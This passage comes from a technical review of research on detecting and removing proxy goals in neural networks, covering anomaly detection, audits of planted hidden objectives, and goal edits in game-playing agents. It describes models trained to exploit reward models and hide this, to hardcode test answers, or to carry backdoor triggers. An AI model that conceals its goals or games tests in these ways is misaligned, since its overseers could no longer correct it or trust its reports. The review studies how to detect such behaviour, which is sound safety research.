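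The erasure also removes part of the intended signal. In the untrusted training programs, 40% are real successes, 10% are fake ones and 50% fail at least one check. If the diamond is present only in the real successes, its presence correlates at about 0.82 with passing every check. By the 1 − ρ² rule from the two-coordinate example, only about a third of the covariance with the truth would survive. A higher ratio of fake to real successes lowers the correlation, so the erasure removes less of the signal. This may explain why PACE beat the other methods when that ratio was high.

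Another method trains a probe to recognise programs that pass some checks and fail others. Such mixed results suggest a failed attempt at tampering, so the probe may also recognise successful attempts. Roger and colleagues note that the text-properties and function-correctness datasets lack strong evidence of this kind, which makes them less realistic.

None of these methods requires anyone to interpret a feature. Neither does the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025), which reports strong performance on measurement tampering. The method trains several classifiers that fit the trusted data and encourages them to disagree confidently on some of the remaining data. Because they all fit the trusted labels, choosing the intended classifier requires a further assumption or more evidence.

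Marks hoped that interpretability would achieve the best result on Redwood's benchmark, and said that if it couldn't, he would worry about its usefulness elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a result on the benchmark using SAE features or circuits, so his claim that camera features would reveal a bad classifier remains untested.

### Noticing an unusual reason without naming it

Researchers might also avoid the judging step. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, then testing whether that reason still applies in each new case. If the footage looks fine for some other reason, the case needs investigation, even if nobody can say what the other reason is.

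Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple ways to detect when a model switches from a correct rule to a faulty one. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions. On a Llama model, detectors using SAE features ranked cases correctly 73–74% of the time, about the same as the 74–76% for raw activations. Detection was often near perfect on arithmetic but near chance on several other tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

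Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the network's loss instead of its activations. They make many small changes to the weights and measure whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. If it doesn't, the network is probably using a different mechanism for the new input. In language models with planted backdoors (triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour), this method ranked the cases correctly at least 98% of the time, even in models whose activations had been deliberately disguised.

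Both approaches assume that the intended mechanism produced the trusted behaviour, which is false if the model learned a proxy goal. The CoinRun agent already ran to the right in the training levels, so it is behaving normally when it runs past a moved coin. Similarly, a classifier that always predicts what humans believe uses its usual mechanism on hard statements. Anomaly detection could flag a model that starts tampering in new situations, but not one that has pursued the proxy from the beginning.

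### Reading a feature by its role

Marks proposes interpreting a feature by how it interacts with other features in a circuit, instead of in isolation. Suppose a model judges whether bridges are safe. A "safe" feature should receive its input from features for steel, spans and loads. A feature for "engineers think it is safe" should also draw on features for inspection reports and what engineers tend to overlook. The two might fire on the same bridges, but an annotator could see that different features feed them. A reader who replied to Marks online similarly suggested that something would be wrong if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, and not merely how to phrase it.

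This would help if the belief feature depended on something recognisable, because the problem would then resemble the camera problem. But annotators would usually have to interpret the neighbouring features from the passages that activate them, which could be ambiguous in the same way.

A network might also compute belief in a way that leaves no visible difference on easy statements. Experts are usually right, so it could use

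belief = truth + correction

where the correction is zero except on questions that experts get wrong. On easy statements, the features behind the correction would be inactive. Ablating them would have no effect, so they would not appear in the circuit, and the circuits for belief and truth would look identical. Hard statements would activate the correction, but annotators would still need to know which way it worked. The network could just as well start from belief and use

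truth = belief + correction

Finding the correction shows that the model represents two different answers. To tell which is true, someone has to understand what the correction represents.

There are practical obstacles too. Marks and colleagues catalogued thousands of feature circuits for behaviours found by an algorithm, but Marks calls this work slapdash and says not all the behaviours seemed real. He leaves open whether listing every circuit a feature belongs to would help anyone understand that feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says current dictionary methods identify active features but not active mechanisms, which the network's parameters implement.

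Johnston and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether roles help. They built some detectors from the estimated effect of each attention head (one unit of an attention layer) on the final answer. These did worse overall than detectors built from activations, ranking cases correctly 64–73% of the time on the Llama model. But in several settings where the activation detectors did no better than chance, the effect detectors did modestly better, so effects seem to carry some separate information. An effect on the final answer is only a crude measure of a component's role, though, and this experiment did not try to distinguish truth from belief.

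### Finding goals that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a goal that others had planted in a language model. One group trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a public replica, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They trained it first on artificial documents, then on demonstrations of the behaviour, and finally on preferences to stop it from disclosing the behaviour.

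Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it. They used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. So the result doesn't show that SAEs could have found the objective on their own. Access to training data would also help much less with a goal that arose from ambiguous data. For example, an auditor could inspect every CoinRun training level without learning which goal the agent had acquired.

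Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how much each tool helped on its own. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models, using two training methods to instil the behaviour and two to conceal it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It had the model continue, as raw text, a variety of openings supplied by another language model.

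SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 general prompts, after a language model had filtered out incoherent ones. In one group of models, the agent identified hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE tool and 1 of 16 without it. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. Another model had learned to hardcode answers to test cases when a programming problem was impossible. The SAE tool showed the agent relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

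Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. They planted each behaviour with narrow training, which tends to change a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. A goal that emerged during broader training might be more diffuse.

A newer approach trains models to describe their own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made almost 700 variants of one base model, each with a known planted behaviour. They trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to make the variants describe their behaviours when asked. The adapter also worked on models trained in other ways. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The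 adapter also produces many false alarms, and often makes a model with no planted behaviour describe invented ones.

Its results on the replica of the 2025 model are more relevant to proxy goals. That model has 52 behaviours that all serve one objective, a high score from reward models. Across 100 questions, the adapter elicited 16 of these behaviours, including one that the model had picked up without direct training, but it never elicited the objective itself.

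Success in all these studies meant naming a behaviour. None deleted the behaviour from the network and tested what remained. An investigator who finds the right answer through text completion can describe the behaviour but doesn't know which features to ablate. SHIFT can delete features without anyone first naming the goal, but only if annotators can tell which features are irrelevant.

A description of a behaviour may still be enough for ordinary retraining, because researchers can use it to create situations that provoke the behaviour and then train against it. With the replica, they could do this for the 16 behaviours the adapter revealed, but the other 36 might remain, along with the objective they serve.

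## What has happened when goals were edited inside trained agents?

Researchers working with small game-playing agents have found something inside a trained agent that influences its actions, changed it, and watched what the agent did next. One of these agents has a known proxy goal, so experiments on it test fairly directly whether editing can remove such a goal.

### A maze agent with two goals

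Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze-solving networks, each with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the network whose cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, this agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner, a proxy for the intended goal of reaching the cheese.

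Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. They examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at a point they call the *decision square*. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those same two points. It is odd that the last one helps, because an agent that can't walk through walls has no use for straight-line distance once it knows the number of steps.

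If an edit removed this network's attraction to the corner, the agent would still have some tendency to go to the cheese. But two of the fifteen networks, the ones trained with the smallest regions, never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, so the same edit might leave them with no goal at all.

The network processes an image of the maze and stores its activations as a stack of grids called *channels*, each laid out roughly like the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high activations wherever the cheese was.

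To check this, they copied the activations of these 11 channels from one maze into another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place and 40% of the time when it was not. A second check covered every open square of 30 mazes and found a smaller contrast. The average change in the agent's action probabilities was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. So the channels carry the cheese's location, but also something else.

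### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues then tried to send the agent to squares they chose. In one cheese channel, they set the activation at the position matching the target square to a high value. The agent often went there, even though they had changed only one of 32,768 activations.

They scored each target by multiplying the probabilities of every move on the direct route and taking the geometric mean, so that long and short routes are comparable. On 13×13 mazes without cheese, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers sound higher than they are. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of taking the direct route without a single deviation, and 0.695 means 2.6%. (The agent can still arrive after a detour.)

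Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. Redirection also worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent still usually headed for the top right. The agent's tendency to go to that corner persisted while the cheese channels were being edited and limited the effect of those edits.

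### Subtracting the cheese and subtracting the corner

A different edit comes closer to deleting a goal. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations at the agent's starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. The difference between the two is the *cheese vector*, which they subtracted at every later step:

a′ = a − (a_cheese − a_none)

At the starting square, a equals a_cheese, so subtracting the vector gives exactly a_none. The later layers then receive the same input as in a maze without cheese, so the agent must behave as it would there. The edit could fail only after the agent has moved, because the vector still comes from the starting square. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector substantially lowered the probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In most of the examples the researchers show, the agent behaved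 as if the cheese were hidden, but in one maze it did not.

The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This suggests that it represents "there is cheese here" more than "go to cheese". The edit made the agent blind to one piece of cheese without changing its interest in cheese in general. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the agent could already see the cheese.

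For the corner, the researchers altered each maze to open a path to the extreme top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this *top-right vector* made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Changing the strength of either vector made little difference.

None of these edits removed the agent's tendency to go to the corner. The successful subtraction removed its tendency to go to the cheese, the intended goal, so it made the misgeneralization worse. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced an agent that ignored cheese and went to the corner. The researchers did not find an edit that made the agent ignore the corner and go to the cheese.

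The corner goal may still be removable despite this failure. The top-right vector measures what changes when a new path opens, and the original maze has no such path, so there may have been little for the subtraction to remove. A better vector might come from comparing activations between two networks, or between mazes where the agent chose differently. A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, applies the same approach to a game in which an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in order before it can reach a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers instead of 15, so researchers have less to search.

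### Blinding a CoinRun agent

The cheese vector changes activations while the agent runs. Researchers can also change the network's weights, which makes the edit permanent and applies it everywhere in the image. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of an agent trained on the original version of CoinRun, in which the coin also lies at the end of every level.

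The researchers used integrated gradients, as SHIFT does, to calculate how much each activation in the third convolutional layer contributed to the critic's estimate of future reward. They then grouped the channels into a few directions and looked at which parts of the screen activated each one. Some directions responded to coins, some to enemies and some to buzzsaws, which kill the agent on contact.

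To blind the agent to an object with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / (v · v)

This removes the component along v before the next layer can use it. It is an orthogonal projection, without the whitening step that LEACE uses to limit damage. Each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit in effect disconnected one channel.

They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by the object it hit. The last column is for the original agent when the game doesn't draw the buzzsaws.

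| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw edit | Left-moving enemy edit | Invisible buzzsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 | 32.20 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 | 0.05 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Several or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit was precise but incomplete. It raised failures from buzzsaws more than thirtyfold without raising other failures. However, an agent that could not see buzzsaws at all failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so by that standard the edit made the agent only about 40% blind to them. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the procedure but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. As with the cheese, the network had ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found.

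Hilton and colleagues made these edits to check their interpretation of the directions, so making the agent worse counted as a success. Dodging buzzsaws is part of the intended task, so the experiment gives little evidence about correcting a goal. They list as an open question whether editing can improve such agents rather than only degrade them.

### Why the coin is harder than the buzzsaw

Buzzsaws appear in different places in different levels, whereas the coin and the end of the level always appear together. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example of the problem this can cause. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level, which always has a coin and a long wall, comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, its estimates would be much the same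 in every training level. But ranking the features by their contribution would lead to different conclusions about the two networks, and deleting the wall feature would lower the first network's estimate and raise the second's.

Hilton and colleagues also propose that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction only if the training data vary at that level (the *diversity hypothesis*). CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the one layer with clear features was the one that located objects. Higher layers seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher. To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on fewer levels, and two of the researchers judged what percentage of each network's features they could interpret. The average was 20% for networks trained on 100 levels and 84% for those trained on 100,000. The judges could partly guess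 which network they were looking at, and the researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

Proxy goals arise where the training data did not vary. If the hypothesis is right, those are the cases in which researchers will struggle to find a clear feature to remove.

### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Another approach is to build the agent so that people can read its concepts from the start. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such agents for nine Atari games. A program first lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties. A second step calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations alone, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a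 series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow.

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves mostly by comparing its paddle's height with its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. Delfosse and colleagues think the opponent's paddle may even have been a more reliable signal than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

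They then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the score of an ordinary deep network trained on pixels. Researchers had already examined such agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave no reason to suspect a problem, because they show which objects matter to an agent but not how it uses them.

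The repair deleted the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. The scores below are for ordinary Pong, where the worst possible score is −21.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Concept agent with the opponent deleted | 17.5 |
| Concept agent with all objects | 17.2 |
| Deep network | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

The agent played no worse without seeing its opponent. It learned to return the ball at steep angles, which made the ball hard for the opponent to catch.

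As in SHIFT, a person judged a readable concept irrelevant, and the training data stayed ambiguous because the ball and the paddle still moved together in the ordinary game. But the researchers deleted the concept before the agent learned to choose actions, so the experiment doesn't show how removing a proxy affects an agent that already depends on it. An agent that relied on the opponent's height would probably play badly at first without it, and would have to learn about the ball.

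Deleting the whole object also mattered. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as distance and left only the objects' properties, agents with neural networks did noticeably worse in one of the nine games, because a network can recalculate a distance from two positions. Decision trees can't do this easily and did worse in six. Deleting only "distance to the opponent" might therefore have no effect on a neural agent.

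The opponent's paddle in Pong is arguably closer to a spurious feature than to a proxy goal, although Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as goal misalignment. When the opponent was hidden, the agent lost its source of information about where the ball was and, unlike the CoinRun agent, did not competently pursue anything.

Their example from another game, Kangaroo, is more clearly about goals. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to stay there. The problem here is the reward itself, and the remedy was different. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the baby, and the agent then completed the level.

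Agents of this kind need someone to supply the right concepts. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory, although in most games their neural agents coped with some errors in the object list. They note that a list of objects is not enough for games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must navigate a maze. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains decision trees directly instead of converting a network into one, which avoids losing information in the conversion. The thesis includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization with such trees and examples of trees retrained in randomised environments.

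### Changing the plan but not the goal

An agent that plans ahead might represent its route separately from its destination. Two studies have found such route representations in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull the boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent's activations at each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The predictions for all the squares showed a plan, which the agent extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

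To show that the agent used this plan, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate for edits at each of the network's three layers, with the rate for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

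| Edited route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

These are the cleanest edits to any of the discovered concepts, and the agent still did what its designers wanted. But the edits changed how the agent reached its goal, not the goal itself. The researchers also had to specify the squares for each level, so this is closer to giving the agent directions than to correcting it.

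In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent and found they could read its plan directly from its channels, without probes. They classified 59 of its 96 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

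They also improved the agent with an edit. It had trained only on 10×10 boards and could not keep long plans stable. When they multiplied the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next by 1.4, the agent solved a 40×40 level. This partly answers the question that Hilton and colleagues left open, but the edit improved the agent's ability on a single level and did not change its goal.

Eight of the channels that don't carry the plan mostly mark the locations of the targets, where the agent's backward planning begins. Editing these channels would come closer to changing what the agent pursues, but it might work like the cheese vector and hide one target without affecting the agent's tendency to push boxes onto targets.

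### Sparse features in newer agents

Researchers have started to train SAEs on agents too. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features of a game-playing agent with human-defined concepts, such as which shape and which bucket the agent chooses. This is a step towards readable features like those in SHIFT, but the concepts describe single moves rather than goals.

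*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes closer to removal. Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. The researchers recorded activations during many attempts at tasks, labelled each attempt by its outcome, and looked for SAE features linked more strongly to a kind of failure called state hallucination than to clean successes. They report that unlearning based on these features reduces state hallucination. The method needs attempts that visibly failed, and a model with a proxy goal would produce none until someone built a situation where the proxy and the intended goal led to different behaviour.

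Researchers can also easily mistake a loss of ability for the removal of a goal. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Pong agents in which only some of the neurons in one layer are ever active. Removing the active neurons dropped the score to −21 in every case, whether an agent had one of them or 64. The agents needed those neurons, but that doesn't show that the neurons encoded a goal, because an agent that had lost only its goal should still be able to hit the ball.

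Probes can sometimes find a goal's location in an agent's activations even when editing those activations doesn't change what the agent does. Arghal and colleagues recovered the goal's position this way in a language-model agent. But when they replaced the activations at a single layer with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved, the agent's action didn't change in any of 456 runs.

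### Which target did the edits reach?

| Agent | How researchers found the concept | What they changed | Intended behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Mini and colleagues | Discovered by inspecting channels | The pull of the cheese, the intended goal | Weaker |
| CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues | Discovered by tracing the critic's estimate | Detection of a hazard | Worse at avoiding that hazard, otherwise intact |
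| Pong, Delfosse and colleagues | Readable by design | The opponent's paddle, the proxy | Intact, after training without the proxy |
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | Discovered with probes for chosen concepts | The route to the goal | Mostly intact |

Only the Pong researchers removed the proxy while keeping the intended behaviour. Their agent was also the only one whose concepts were readable by design and the only one trained after the removal, so the comparison can't show which difference made the repair work. Readable concepts made the problem easy to find, but the training may have contributed most to the repair, since it gave the agent an incentive to learn about the ball.

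The maze agent is the better model of the problem that worries safety researchers, because its proxy is a destination it competently reaches. It also had a working alternative, since it already went to the cheese in most mazes. Even so, Mini and colleagues could strengthen the pull of the corner but not weaken it.

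## What if the goal is spread across the network or is not a feature at all?

The maze agent still tended to go to the corner, whatever Mini and colleagues subtracted from its activations. They may have subtracted the wrong vector, or there may have been no single vector to find. Several parts of a network can carry the same information, and some concepts need more than one direction. A dictionary can also miss part of a concept or split it across several features. The goal might not be a variable inside the network at all.

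### Backups and counterweights

A language model gives each possible next word a score, its *logit*, and each layer adds something to that score. If a layer adds 1 to the right answer's logit, replacing its output with something irrelevant should lower the logit by at least 1. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the logit often falls by much less. They gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. This compensation, which happens without retraining, is called *self-repair*. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain the effect.

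Some of the repair came from a later attention layer that added more to the answer than before. The rest came from later MLP layers, which normally lower the favoured answer's logit but now lowered it less. These two mechanisms have very different consequences for someone deleting a proxy goal. Suppose a component P adds 1 to the score of the proxy's preferred action.

- With a *backup*, another component gets the same information by a different route and adds 0.7 once P is gone. The network still acts on the proxy.
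- With a *counterweight*, a later component always subtracts 70% of whatever P adds, so P's net contribution was only ever 0.3. Deleting P removes the 1 and the −0.7 together, and nothing of the proxy remains.

In both cases the score falls by only 0.3, so the size of the drop doesn't show whether the deletion worked. The 70% figure combines both mechanisms. In the Chinchilla model, the MLP layers' share of the repair grew with depth, and they accounted for almost all of it after ablations at layer 23 of 32.

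Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text by removing single attention heads from several model families. Repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied so much between words that no single percentage describes it. On some words, the model did better without the head. They also found that some of the repair happens without any other component compensating. Before computing logits, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. By a very rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling can't restore a deleted concept, but it enlarges any trace that the deletion missed.

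Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is mostly counterweights. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and measured the contribution E of 81 directions in later layers:

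E = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and it was negative for 52 of those, which makes them counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between. At λ = 0 the original neurons carry no signal, so whatever a direction still contributes, called its "own" contribution, must come from another route. If those neurons represented a proxy, this contribution would remain after they were deleted.

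Their analysis also shows why the value used for an ablation matters. Suppose a neuron is at 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Setting it to 0 removes the information, since the neuron no longer varies, but it also pushes every verdict towards "false", because 0 is even further from 3 than 1 is. SAE features are less prone to this because they are normally at 0 when their concept is absent.

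Components often oppose each other even when nobody has ablated anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to reverse part of the previous layer's. Some features an SAE finds at one layer may therefore disappear at the next, and ablating them would change little. When they removed a layer's contribution entirely, the next layer could restore part of it, most strongly early in the network. They warn that such a drastic edit puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

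Larger models may compensate less for removed components. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used sentences in which John gives a drink to somebody and the model has to name the other person mentioned, Mary. They removed enough attention heads to take away 0.5 logits of support for the right name. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for the entire loss. In one with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits were not recovered. Much of the difference came from heads that normally counteract this support, lowering the right name's score by 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one.

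But the large model still had backups. In a related test, Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits of support and stopped selected backup heads from changing their output. The loss in the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.58 to 0.88. It took 34 heads to account for most of the positive response in that model, compared with one in a 1-billion-parameter model. This is only one task, but it suggests that total repair can be smaller even when the backups are harder to list.

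### Features that look unimportant one at a time

Redundancy also makes it harder to choose what to delete, because SHIFT ranks each feature by the effect of removing it alone. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for "nurse" are the sum of a names feature and a pronouns feature, capped at 3, and both features are at 4. Deleting either one leaves the log-odds at 3, so each has an indirect effect of zero. Integrated gradients would also give zero, because the log-odds stay at 3 as either feature alone is reduced to 0. Deleting both would bring the log-odds to 0, but neither would rank high enough to be considered for deletion.

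*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a case like this in transformers trained to sort. Across ten training runs, ablating components from a selected group one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating the whole group lowered it by 43.8. In one run, ablating the components one at a time raised accuracy slightly, but ablating them together lowered it from 73% to zero.

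Self-repair didn't prevent SHIFT from working on the biographies, where it ablated dozens of features at once. The best evidence of redundancy in an agent comes from the CoinRun experiment by Hilton and colleagues, where the agent could still detect many buzzsaws after the edit. The studies of self-repair all looked at next-word prediction, and none removed a goal.

### What a dictionary leaves behind

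Ablation leaves the SAE's error term in place. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, this term accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and even 1% is enough to hold a concept. An activation with 512 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, has a total variance of 512. A concept that adds 1 or −1 along a single direction, equally often, has a variance of 1, or about 0.2% of the total. An error of 1% could therefore hold five such concepts.

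Whether the error holds the concept depends on the case. In the grammar test, deleting a few features was enough even with the errors left in. However, removing the errors of the residual stream instead severely disrupted Marks and colleagues' model, so those errors contained something it needed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablating selected features, again with the error kept, for several tasks that a model picks up from its prompt. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Where it fell only slightly, the rest of the ability may have been in the error term or in features that nobody selected.

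*Feature splitting*, which Karvonen and colleagues suspected in larger dictionaries, can also keep a concept off the annotator's list. The names feature in the earlier toy case had a mean effect of 0.167, above SHIFT's threshold of 0.1. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces it with one feature for common names and one for rarer names, each active in half of the nurses' biographies. Each would have a mean effect of about 0.083, so neither would make the list, even though the classifier depends on names as much as before.

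*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a version of this called *feature sharding*, in which several features share a concept but each is active only in some unrelated context. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to definite articles and another to possessives such as "whose", but adding either one raised the model's chance of producing the word "aim" by a similar amount. An annotator who judges features by the passages that activate them could easily delete one and keep the other.

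How far a concept spreads depends partly on the dictionary's training. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries for a video model by deleting the features that a probe relied on most to recognise actions. With a standard SAE, removing 50 features lowered the probe's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. With an SAE trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame, removing only 10 lowered it from 20.2% to 10.9%. Even the random seed can matter, because a feature in one dictionary may correspond to several in another trained with a different seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore also builds replacements from weighted sums of many features.

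When other features have absorbed a concept, as in the earlier case of pigs and mammals, ablating the concept's own feature leaves part of it in features that an annotator has good reason to keep. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents serving food and the second represents being female. A "waitress" feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) has absorbed "female". At an activation of 5 it contributes (4, 3), so the later layers still receive 3 units of "female" after someone ablates the separate "female" feature. Ablating "waitress" as well would remove those 3 units, but also the 4 units of "serving food".

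LEACE avoids all of these problems because it doesn't use a dictionary, but it needs labels for the concept.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

It takes at least two numbers to specify a goal that is a location. If the maze agent represented its target as a column and a row, an edit that removed only the column direction would leave the row, and the agent would presumably still go to the top of the maze. This is easy to fix with labels for both numbers, since LEACE can remove several directions at once. But finding one direction that affects behaviour isn't enough to tell whether there is another.

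A concept can also depend on how strongly a feature is active. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) traces how a model trained on Python code decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One channel holds the average number of opening brackets so far, so its value is higher inside a nested list than inside a flat one. A later attention head compares this value with a threshold. Before that comparison, "nested" has no separate direction, and zeroing the channel would also remove "inside a list". Removing only the nesting would require capping the channel at its value for flat lists, but an annotator who had labelled the channel "inside a list" would have no reason to try this.

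Linear erasers also miss the nonlinear codes described earlier, and nonlinear erasers need labels for the concept too.

### A tendency that never varies

All of these methods look for something inside the network that varies, but an agent that always moves right may not need any such thing. It could have a fixed preference for one action, with no representation of "right" as a target. This is a hypothetical argument, not an experimental finding, but a toy agent shows why the usual methods would work poorly here.

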